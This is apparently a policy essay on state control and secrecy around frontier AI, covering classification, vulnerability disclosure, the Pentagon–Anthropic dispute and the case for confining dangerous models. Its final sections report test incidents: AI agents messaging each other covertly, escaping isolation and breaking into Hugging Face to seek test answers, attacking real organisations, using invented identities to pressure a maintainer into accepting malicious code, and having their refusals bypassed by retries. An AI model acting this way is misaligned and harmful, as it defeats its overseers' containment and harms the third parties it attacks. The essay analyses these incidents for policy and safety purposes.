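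Suppose a university team believes that the NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is so low that it includes programs that only find flaws already known to the public. Officials reply that classified tests show otherwise. They may be telling the truth, but neither the team nor a legislator's aide without a clearance can check whether the decision was sound. Officials can therefore win the argument even if they are hiding nothing improper and don't want more power.

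There are early signs of such a process. The June 2026 order classifies the testing of models for this purpose. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) says that within days of the order, the administration had reportedly told CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

The rest of Leicht's argument is a forecast, and some of his own evidence counts against it. CAISI regained influence after seeming close to disappearing, which he attributes to its competence. When an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the private research groups Redwood Research and METR examined what had gone wrong. Much of the expertise in AI is still outside government, above all in the companies that build the models. Leicht's main remedy is therefore for independent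 evaluators to become better at testing models than the NSA, which would make it hard to claim that only cleared agencies are competent. This would work only while the evaluators have access to the models and can publish at least part of what they find.

### Nuclear information and the *Progressive* case

Unlike the ordinary classification rules, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covers research that the government neither owns nor controls, which makes it the strongest American precedent for keeping private research secret. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two researchers from AI safety organisations, the act creates a category called Restricted Data, which now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they require, and on the use of that material to generate energy. Such data are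 "born secret", which means they are classified automatically, no matter who discovers them. A physicist who works out a new bomb design at home has created a government secret, even if she has never seen a classified document.

Under the act, information stays secret unless an official acts to release it, which reverses the usual default. The government has still released a good deal, more than the incentives described above would lead one to expect. Congress revised the act in 1954 to help a civilian nuclear industry develop, declared that the free exchange of ideas was essential to science, and allowed declassification where it posed no "undue risk". The Energy Department keeps a list of what it has released since 1946. Companies that wanted to build reactors gave officials a reason to declassify information, which the ordinary classification system rarely does.

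Only one court has confronted the born-secret rule directly. In 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Such an order is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, and American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The Wisconsin judge thought the article met that test, and reasoned that a nuclear war could end free speech along with everything else.

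The ban ended when the government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with similar information. No higher court had ruled, so the decision binds no other court. The case also shows a practical weakness of injunctions, because this one restrained a magazine while similar information came out elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much the act's secrecy has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them, and no terrorist group is publicly known to have one. But building a bomb takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium as well as knowledge. Both materials are scarce and hard to make, and that may have limited the spread more than secrecy has.

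### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher describe how Congress could extend this model to AI. A new law would let certain agencies classify particular kinds of AI research, including work at universities and private companies. Researchers could publish their results only after the government declassified them. The aim would be to keep methods for building dangerous systems from hostile states and criminals. Mark and Scher consider this policy sound, together with a licensing system for releasing models, but they do not argue that it should take priority over other policies.

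Arnold (2025) is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, he nonetheless argues that the government should treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets, and require clearances for the people who work on them. He thinks commercial companies can't defend themselves against Chinese intelligence. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. His plan would keep secrecy narrow, as the commissions wanted, but it relies on officials to resist moving models into the highest tier when in doubt.

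The law would make either plan difficult. No existing statute authorises agencies to classify private AI research, and under current Supreme Court doctrine an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a power this important. Even with permission, the government would have to persuade courts to enforce the secrecy against people who wanted to publish, as it had to in 1971 and 1979. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. In September 2025, they saw no demonstration of destruction by AI comparable to the hydrogen bomb tests the government could point to in 1979.

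The attack on Hugging Face has since given the government a real incident to cite. But the government would still have trouble meeting the test for a particular research paper, because the damage would be hard to call immediate. Somebody would have to read the paper, train a model with it and then use the model to do harm, which could take months and might never happen.

Officials would have a better chance of defending restrictions on the models themselves in court. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect the algorithms used to train a model, since people write them and discuss them with each other, but not the model's weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. They also think courts would accept a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal more readily than a ban on publishing research. These are informed predictions, since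 the Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech.

Secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI than it was for nuclear physics. Someone who learns a better way to train a model can try it on a computer and email it abroad, whereas building a bomb from a known design still requires nuclear material. As in other secrecy cases, proving a leak in open court could also reveal more than the leak did.

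### What secrecy protects

Secrecy has sometimes worked very well, and even Moynihan, who criticised it, called it "at times terribly necessary". In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues chose not to publish results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Mark and Scher's source suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. The decision was made by a few scientists who understood the subject, and they withheld only particular findings, without a law or formal classification.

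Agencies have two good reasons to keep some information about AI secret. First, developers who know the exact tasks that officials use to measure hacking ability can train a model to fail those tasks while keeping the ability, and so escape review. Second, details of what a dangerous model can do may help attackers. A criminal who reads that a certain model can break into a certain kind of hospital network learns which model to steal and what to ask it for.

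De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but she cites American export rules as a precedent for publishing the thresholds for control. For decades the government published the encryption key length, or the computing performance, at which a product came under control, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how officials judged the threat. She wants the same for AI, with published categories of dangerous capability, a stated standard of evidence and a known decision procedure, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will face review.

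The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because an engineer can look up the length of an encryption key but not a model's hacking ability. The closest equivalent is the amount of computation used in training. Several laws and bills set a threshold for it, including 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in a bill now before Congress. De Mooy concedes that developers can get around such a threshold. A company could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under the American figure, or use a more efficient method to get the same ability from less computation. It could also improve the model after the main training run with little extra computation. She would therefore use the published threshold only to decide which models officials examine, then have those models tested for dangerous capabilities, and let officials revise the criteria as the technology changes.

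Officials can justify hiding the test questions to prevent gaming and hiding particular findings to protect hospitals. Neither reason justifies hiding how many models they have reviewed, how long the reviews took or how they ended, all of which De Mooy wants the government to publish every year. The White House has kept its whole framework for these reviews unpublished, which is more secrecy than either reason requires.

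## Why states want powerful AI for themselves

Officials who fear blame, or who classify out of habit, may confine an AI system that nobody in their agency much wants. Security agencies also have a reason to confine the systems they value, because some capabilities, unlike a benefits office's chatbot, are worth more when others lack them. For example, an intelligence service that reads a foreign ministry's email through a software flaw loses its access once the software's maker learns of the flaw and repairs it.

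A model that finds such flaws raises the same problem on a larger scale. If the NSA alone could run it, the agency would have a supply of flaws that nobody else knew about. If software companies could run it too, they would repair many of the same flaws, which would make banks and hospitals safer but leave the NSA with fewer ways into foreign systems. The United States already has a procedure for deciding whether to keep each flaw secret or have it repaired.

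### How the United States decides whether to keep a flaw

Officials call the procedure the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, "equities" being government jargon for agencies' interests. It covers flaws known to the government but not to the public. The Obama administration established it, and the first Trump administration published its charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the publication to concern about hoarded exploits, after the government lost control of classified hacking tools and others used them in large attacks. One of these tools was EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows. The Shadow Brokers group posted it online in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread through British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many hospitals had not installed it.

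The White House's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), requires the government to disclose a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. The agency that found the flaw submits it with a recommendation, and other agencies have five working days to object. If they cannot agree, a review board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or law enforcement and the risk to relations with companies and allies. If the government keeps a flaw, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

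Ten government bodies have seats on the board, and no software maker, hospital or member of Congress does. The CIA, the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, all have an interest in using flaws. The Defense Department's representation includes the NSA, which also runs the board's secretariat. The other members are Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office.

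Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the charter, had earlier led the NSA's hacking unit. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) recounts his argument that the government needs some flaws to pursue very capable adversaries who might otherwise go undetected. The Open Technology Institute's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) welcomed the publication of what it called a highly secretive process. Zetter points out in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that exceptions in the process let agencies withhold some flaws from review altogether. Congress's intelligence committees learn how many flaws are withheld this way, but the public does not.

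The few public figures show little about how the board decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years. The yearly review therefore does sometimes lead the government to disclose a flaw it had kept, though users of the affected products stayed exposed in the meantime. Nobody outside the government can calculate how often it chooses disclosure without knowing how many flaws it kept. ODNI also reported that it did not know how many of the disclosed flaws had been fixed.

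AI could overwhelm a process of this size. Project Glasswing gives selected firms Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to secure important software. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites Anthropic's claim that these firms found more than ten thousand flaws. Anthropic has not released the underlying data, but even a tenth of that number would be too many for a board that meets monthly to debate one by one. AI also probably makes it less valuable to keep a flaw secret, since a rival with a similar model may find it within weeks.

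A government can preserve that value by limiting who may run the models. The NSA therefore has an interest in how widely companies release them, and since June 2026 its director has decided which models count as covered frontier models. No public evidence shows that this interest has affected a decision, but such an effect would be hard to detect because the process is classified.

### Two meanings of securitisation

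International relations scholars use the term "securitisation" for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the concept in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). On their account, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and claims that it justifies measures outside ordinary political procedure. They call this a "securitising move", and the issue becomes securitised only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. The theory concerns how people come to treat an issue as an emergency, whether or not the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can bargain over them.

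Leicht uses "securitisation" more loosely in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He says AI becomes more securitised whenever capabilities, or decisions about them, move from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment. He places technologies on a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project at one end and consumer electronics near the other.

Giving the NSA's director a say over commercial models is securitisation under Leicht's definition, even if nobody declares an emergency. It would meet the 1998 definition only if the public or Congress had also accepted AI as a threat that justifies exceptional powers. Leicht's definition is useful for studying who controls AI, while the older one helps explain why people accept a transfer of control.

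### Leicht's case that states will take control

In his later essay *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts that governments will take control of frontier AI. He starts from the premise that the technology threatens the state's monopoly on violence. Today the dangerous models belong to a few careful organisations, but he expects open-weight models that run on consumer hardware to gain the same capabilities. His premise is partly a forecast, since he admits that nobody has yet seen the harm this wider spread would cause.

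He then argues that companies cannot give officials the assurances they want. A company can say that there will probably be few jailbreaks, or that a rival would need some time to copy a model by training another on its answers. Intelligence officials and frightened politicians will not accept such answers. This is his best-supported premise, because it follows from the incentives of anyone who will take the blame for a failure.

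Next, he expects companies to cooperate without being forced, because they fear something worse if they refuse, many of them are alarmed by their own products, and they need the government's goodwill to keep building. Companies have mostly cooperated on decisions about when to release a model. But when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's conditions, Anthropic refused and went to court.

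Finally, Leicht argues that states have the means to take and keep control of powerful AI. After each incident, some part of the government overreaches and then retreats, but a few of the new restrictions survive. Officials could eventually use advanced AI itself to monitor chips and find unauthorised development. He thinks state control is so likely that he recommends shaping the process rather than opposing it.

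### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep a powerful kind of software to itself, and failed. Until 1996 it regulated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. They could usually export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with borrowed computers. American customers could buy 128-bit versions, which had too many possible keys for any computer to search.

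Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, and Bernstein challenged those too. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so, as in the *Progressive* case, the dispute ended without a precedent from a higher court.

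The new rules of January 2000 let companies export encryption of any key length to most buyers after a single technical review, though not to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Developers could post public source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuit contributed to this change, but commercial pressure probably mattered more, since foreign companies were selling strong products that American companies could not export. The old controls were also easy to evade. When MIT Press printed the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book, anyone could legally carry it abroad and scan it.

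Even so, the controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade. They also left weaknesses behind. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which by then were trivial to break.

This history counts against the claim in Leicht's earlier essay that securitisation is irreversible. The national security establishment had controlled encryption for decades and had strong reasons to continue, but it gave up most of its power over commercial products once the controls became expensive and ineffective.

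### How far chips and data centres change the comparison

Leicht replies that encryption was too elusive for any state to control, whereas AI depends on chips, huge data centres and a lot of capital. Bernstein could write his program on an ordinary computer, but a company training a frontier model has to buy many thousands of specialised chips, connect them to a large power supply and keep its investors confident for years. Officials can easily find such a company and put pressure on it through its suppliers, landlord or bank.

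The reply works well for training new frontier models in the United States, but less well once a model exists, because running a copy takes far less hardware than training the model did. American control of data centres also stops at the border, and Leicht notes that the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The American government can make it harder for American firms to host those models, but it cannot prevent a Chinese company from publishing them.

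A state can therefore probably keep the newest capabilities scarce for a while, which it could not do with encryption. How long depends on how quickly others catch up and whether they publish what they build. For a security agency, a one-year lead may justify the effort, even if permanent control is impossible.

### Why control may not be inevitable

Leicht himself was more sceptical in March 2025. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he argued that the government had little reason to take over an industry that was already winning. Private investors were funding American progress, competition kept companies improving their models, and models with potential military uses also earned money from ordinary customers. Nuclear weapons had no such market, so the government had to direct and pay for their development. Computers and the internet, however, had remained mostly commercial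 despite their great importance to states. Leicht also thought that the technology investors in President Trump's coalition would resist intervention.

In that essay he suggested that people who predicted securitisation were helping to cause it. An established AI company benefits if newcomers need government connections and expensive security. A defence contractor benefits if people believe a large military programme is coming. Safety advocates may find Republicans more receptive to warnings about national security than to proposals for regulation. Other organisations then start describing their own work in security terms to avoid being left out, which makes the prediction more accurate.

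The two essays are partly compatible, because he allowed from the start that a shock could overcome the obstacles. His political forecast has still held up poorly. He expected the administration's allies to resist intervention, but the administration has intervened repeatedly. The commercial argument has held up better. Private companies still build and sell the frontier models, and the government has mostly influenced their decisions without taking over the cost of development.

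### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the terms on which a state may use a model it already has. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A $200 million contract followed in July 2025. That September, the department insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful uses", according to a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

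Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon denied wanting either mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman said was illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about what the military would do than about who could forbid it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, but he thought current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

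On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. The designation barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

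The government had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of reasons "slim". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

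On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the opposite way under the other statute, two to one. The main question was whether a supplier can create a supply chain risk by openly limiting its own product. The majority read the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's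 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon has a reasonable concern about reliability, since a commander would not want to discover in combat that a supplier disapproves of an order. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for the America First Policy Institute that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system on which missions depend. Concern about reliability is a good reason to buy from someone else or to settle the conditions before signing, but a weaker reason for a designation that also restricts other companies' purchases, since Anthropic had stated its limits in advance.

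In October the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The California ruling against the wider restrictions remains in place, so the rest of the government may still use them. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

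The dispute shows that a state may value control over a model more than the model itself. The Pentagon gave up one of the best systems available rather than accept two conditions on activities it said it had no plans to undertake. But it did not try to keep Claude from anyone outside defence work, so the case is poor evidence that the state wanted the model only for itself. Other parts of the security establishment may have chosen differently. In spring 2026, the newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the designation.

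### Proposals for a national AI project

Some people think the state should go further and bring frontier development inside a secured national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted such a project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that the government would become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028 and that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

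For such a project, Aschenbrenner wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks, staff with security clearances working in rooms built for secret material, and controls that prevent any one person from running code alone. These measures would protect the model's weights and also what he called algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a laboratory train a better model with the same computing power. With those methods and the necessary chips, a thief could build the next model instead of only having a copy of the current one.

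*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scale for such security. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to resist.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably resist |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
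| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND's measures for SL5 include a completely isolated network. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

Isolation on this scale would make it hard to run a business. A company that sells a model over the internet has to run it on connected servers, where its weights are more exposed. A project that kept its best model entirely offline would give up the income that, according to Leicht, has paid for American progress. The government would have to replace that money, or let the project sell weaker models and protect only the strongest.

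Recruitment would suffer too, because American security clearances normally require citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked researchers through a leading AI conference, found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become American citizens, so the figures overstate how many people a clearance rule would exclude. Other researchers would refuse to join because they could not publish or talk freely with colleagues elsewhere. Those who did join would probably work more slowly, since people who cannot see each other's results tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

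Secrecy would also cut the project off from outside criticism, much as classified testing does now. Critics inside the project might have little more influence. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and some 70 other Manhattan Project scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition was sent up the chain of command but never reached him, and it remained classified for years. For AI, losing outside criticism could do technical as well as political harm, because outside researchers often find faults that a developer has missed.

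Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object on different grounds in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They take the security risks of AI seriously but expect an American attempt at a monopoly to alarm China and invite sabotage, and a project with enormous data centres would be hard to hide. If they are right, the isolation meant to protect the country's lead would also make the project a target.

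### Whether theft would cost more

Supporters of a secured project reply that theft would be worse than all these drawbacks. Aschenbrenner argued that a laboratory is better off working at 90 percent of its former speed and keeping its discoveries than working at full speed and having everything stolen. A single company cannot easily accept the slowdown, because its domestic competitors would overtake it, so he saw a role for the government in requiring every company to accept it.

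His comparison assumes that theft is certain without the extra security and impossible with it. A rough calculation can relax both assumptions. Suppose a project is *L* months ahead of its rival, and a successful theft would wipe out the lead. Without extra security the chance of theft is *p*. With it the chance falls to *q*, but the work takes *d* months longer. Security increases the expected lead if

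(*L* − *d*) × (1 − *q*) > *L* × (1 − *p*), so *d* < *L* × (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

If the project has a 12-month lead and extra security would cut the chance of theft from 40 percent to 10 percent, it should accept a delay of up to four months. A two-year programme running at 90 percent of its former speed takes about 2.7 months longer, so Aschenbrenner's slowdown would be worthwhile. At 80 percent speed it takes six months longer, which is too long to justify the security. If the initial chance of theft were only 15 percent, even a one-month delay would be too much. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the loss of outside criticism, which affects how safe the model is rather than when it arrives.

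The Manhattan Project suggests that *q* would not be close to zero. It had isolated sites, strict compartments and military guards, but the Los Alamos physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a near copy in 1949. Ordinary commercial arrangements also have weaknesses. According to Resilient Cyber, Bloomberg reported in 2026 that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's contractors. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, however.

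Much of the protection does not require a national project. RAND wrote its security levels for private developers. Such a developer could keep the weights of its strongest model under the tightest controls and still let outside testers query the model through a monitored connection. That would give up some of SL5's security but preserve some of the outside criticism that a sealed project loses.

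## When confinement is warranted

Officials can have poor motives for confining an AI system and still be right to confine it. The case for confinement has four premises, which must all hold for the same system and the same measure: the system could do severe harm that is hard to reverse, its own safeguards are not reliable enough, confinement lowers the risk, and the time gained is worth the usefulness lost. An argument that justifies isolating a hacking model while its developer tests it may not justify keeping the finished product from foreign hospitals.

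### Severe harm that is hard to undo

The best public evidence on severity comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures how far AI models get in attacking simulated computer networks. One of its simulations, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with limited access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve before April 2025.

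A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six could be luck, since there were only ten attempts each time. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress. No model had completed it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

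The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An attacker whom nobody notices can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, five attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. In a guarded network, the first failure may alert someone who shuts the attacker out. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them. But the model's results were still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit for each attempt, so an attacker with more money could probably do better.

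Many rural hospitals and local utilities run small, weakly defended networks, so severe harm is plausible even on AISI's cautious reading. Some of that harm would be permanent, since restoring a hospital's computers from backups doesn't undo the theft of patient records.

The case for confinement also depends on whether a government can reverse the decision to allow a model. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the company's own servers, but it can't withdraw weights it has published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Officials therefore have much more reason to act before a company publishes a dangerous model's weights than before it offers the model on a website, which they could later ask it to close.

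### Tests that reached real targets

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models they were testing had taken hostile action against real organisations or people. The models were running as agents, pursuing a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the most serious case. In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service and used flaws in that service to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to their test, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents rarely gave up,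 even when a task appeared impossible. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93 percent were among the 198 (out of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the access on, so the models had not defeated any barrier. They mostly treated the real computers as part of the exercise. In one case, malicious software that a model published ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

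AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models and identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst incident, an agent used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to think it could succeed only by going outside the task, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

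### How far a model's own safeguards can be trusted

Testers often switch off a model's protective filters to find out everything it can do, so these incidents show little about how well the filters on public products work. The limited evidence available suggests that they do work. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. But both companies were assessing their own products after a public embarrassment, and neither tested the safeguards against a determined criminal looking for a jailbreak.

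The incidents are more informative about training, which is supposed to make a model behave well even without filters. Anthropic's models had received their usual safety training. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning and continued the attack each time. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious software would be unacceptable if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The three models faced different situations, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring that newer models behave better.

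OpenAI's agents were inconsistent as well. Some read the message board and declined to take part in what they called unethical activity. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after taking a different agent's post as permission. A model that can break into computers needs some control besides its own judgement if it accepts permission from an agent it doesn't know.

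The premise is easier to establish for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor how people use the model or block their accounts. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users with the weights can often undo that training. AISI's testers didn't need to undo it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When the model occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

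### When isolation fails

OpenAI had tested the barrier around its agents and thought it sound. The weak point was a service that let the agents install software packages, the sort of connection people add to make an isolated system useful. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies an older argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow to AI. Perrow held that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. If Perrow is right, officials should use isolation to make escapes rarer but still plan for one.

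People also failed to act on warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests, and the agents soon found new ways out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to look at, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier failures therefore depends mostly on OpenAI.

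It is hard to measure how much isolation reduces the risk. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8 percent of AISI's runs, where the internet was open, and in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic found breaches in about one run in 23,500. These rates are hard to compare because Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations and its tests covered different tasks. AISI's runs were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. No agent tried to break the barrier around AISI's own internal systems, so the fact that it held is weak evidence of its strength.

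Confidence in isolation can also lead people to drop other protections. Anthropic notes that running a model without its usual safeguards is safe only if the test environment really is contained. A small calculation shows how much then depends on the barrier. Let *S* be the chance that a model without safeguards attacks an outside system it can reach, *s* the same chance with safeguards, and *f* the chance that isolation fails. An isolated model without safeguards causes an attack with probability *f* × *S*, and a connected model with safeguards does so with probability *s*. Isolation is the safer choice only if

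*f* × *S* < *s*, so *f* < *s*/*S*

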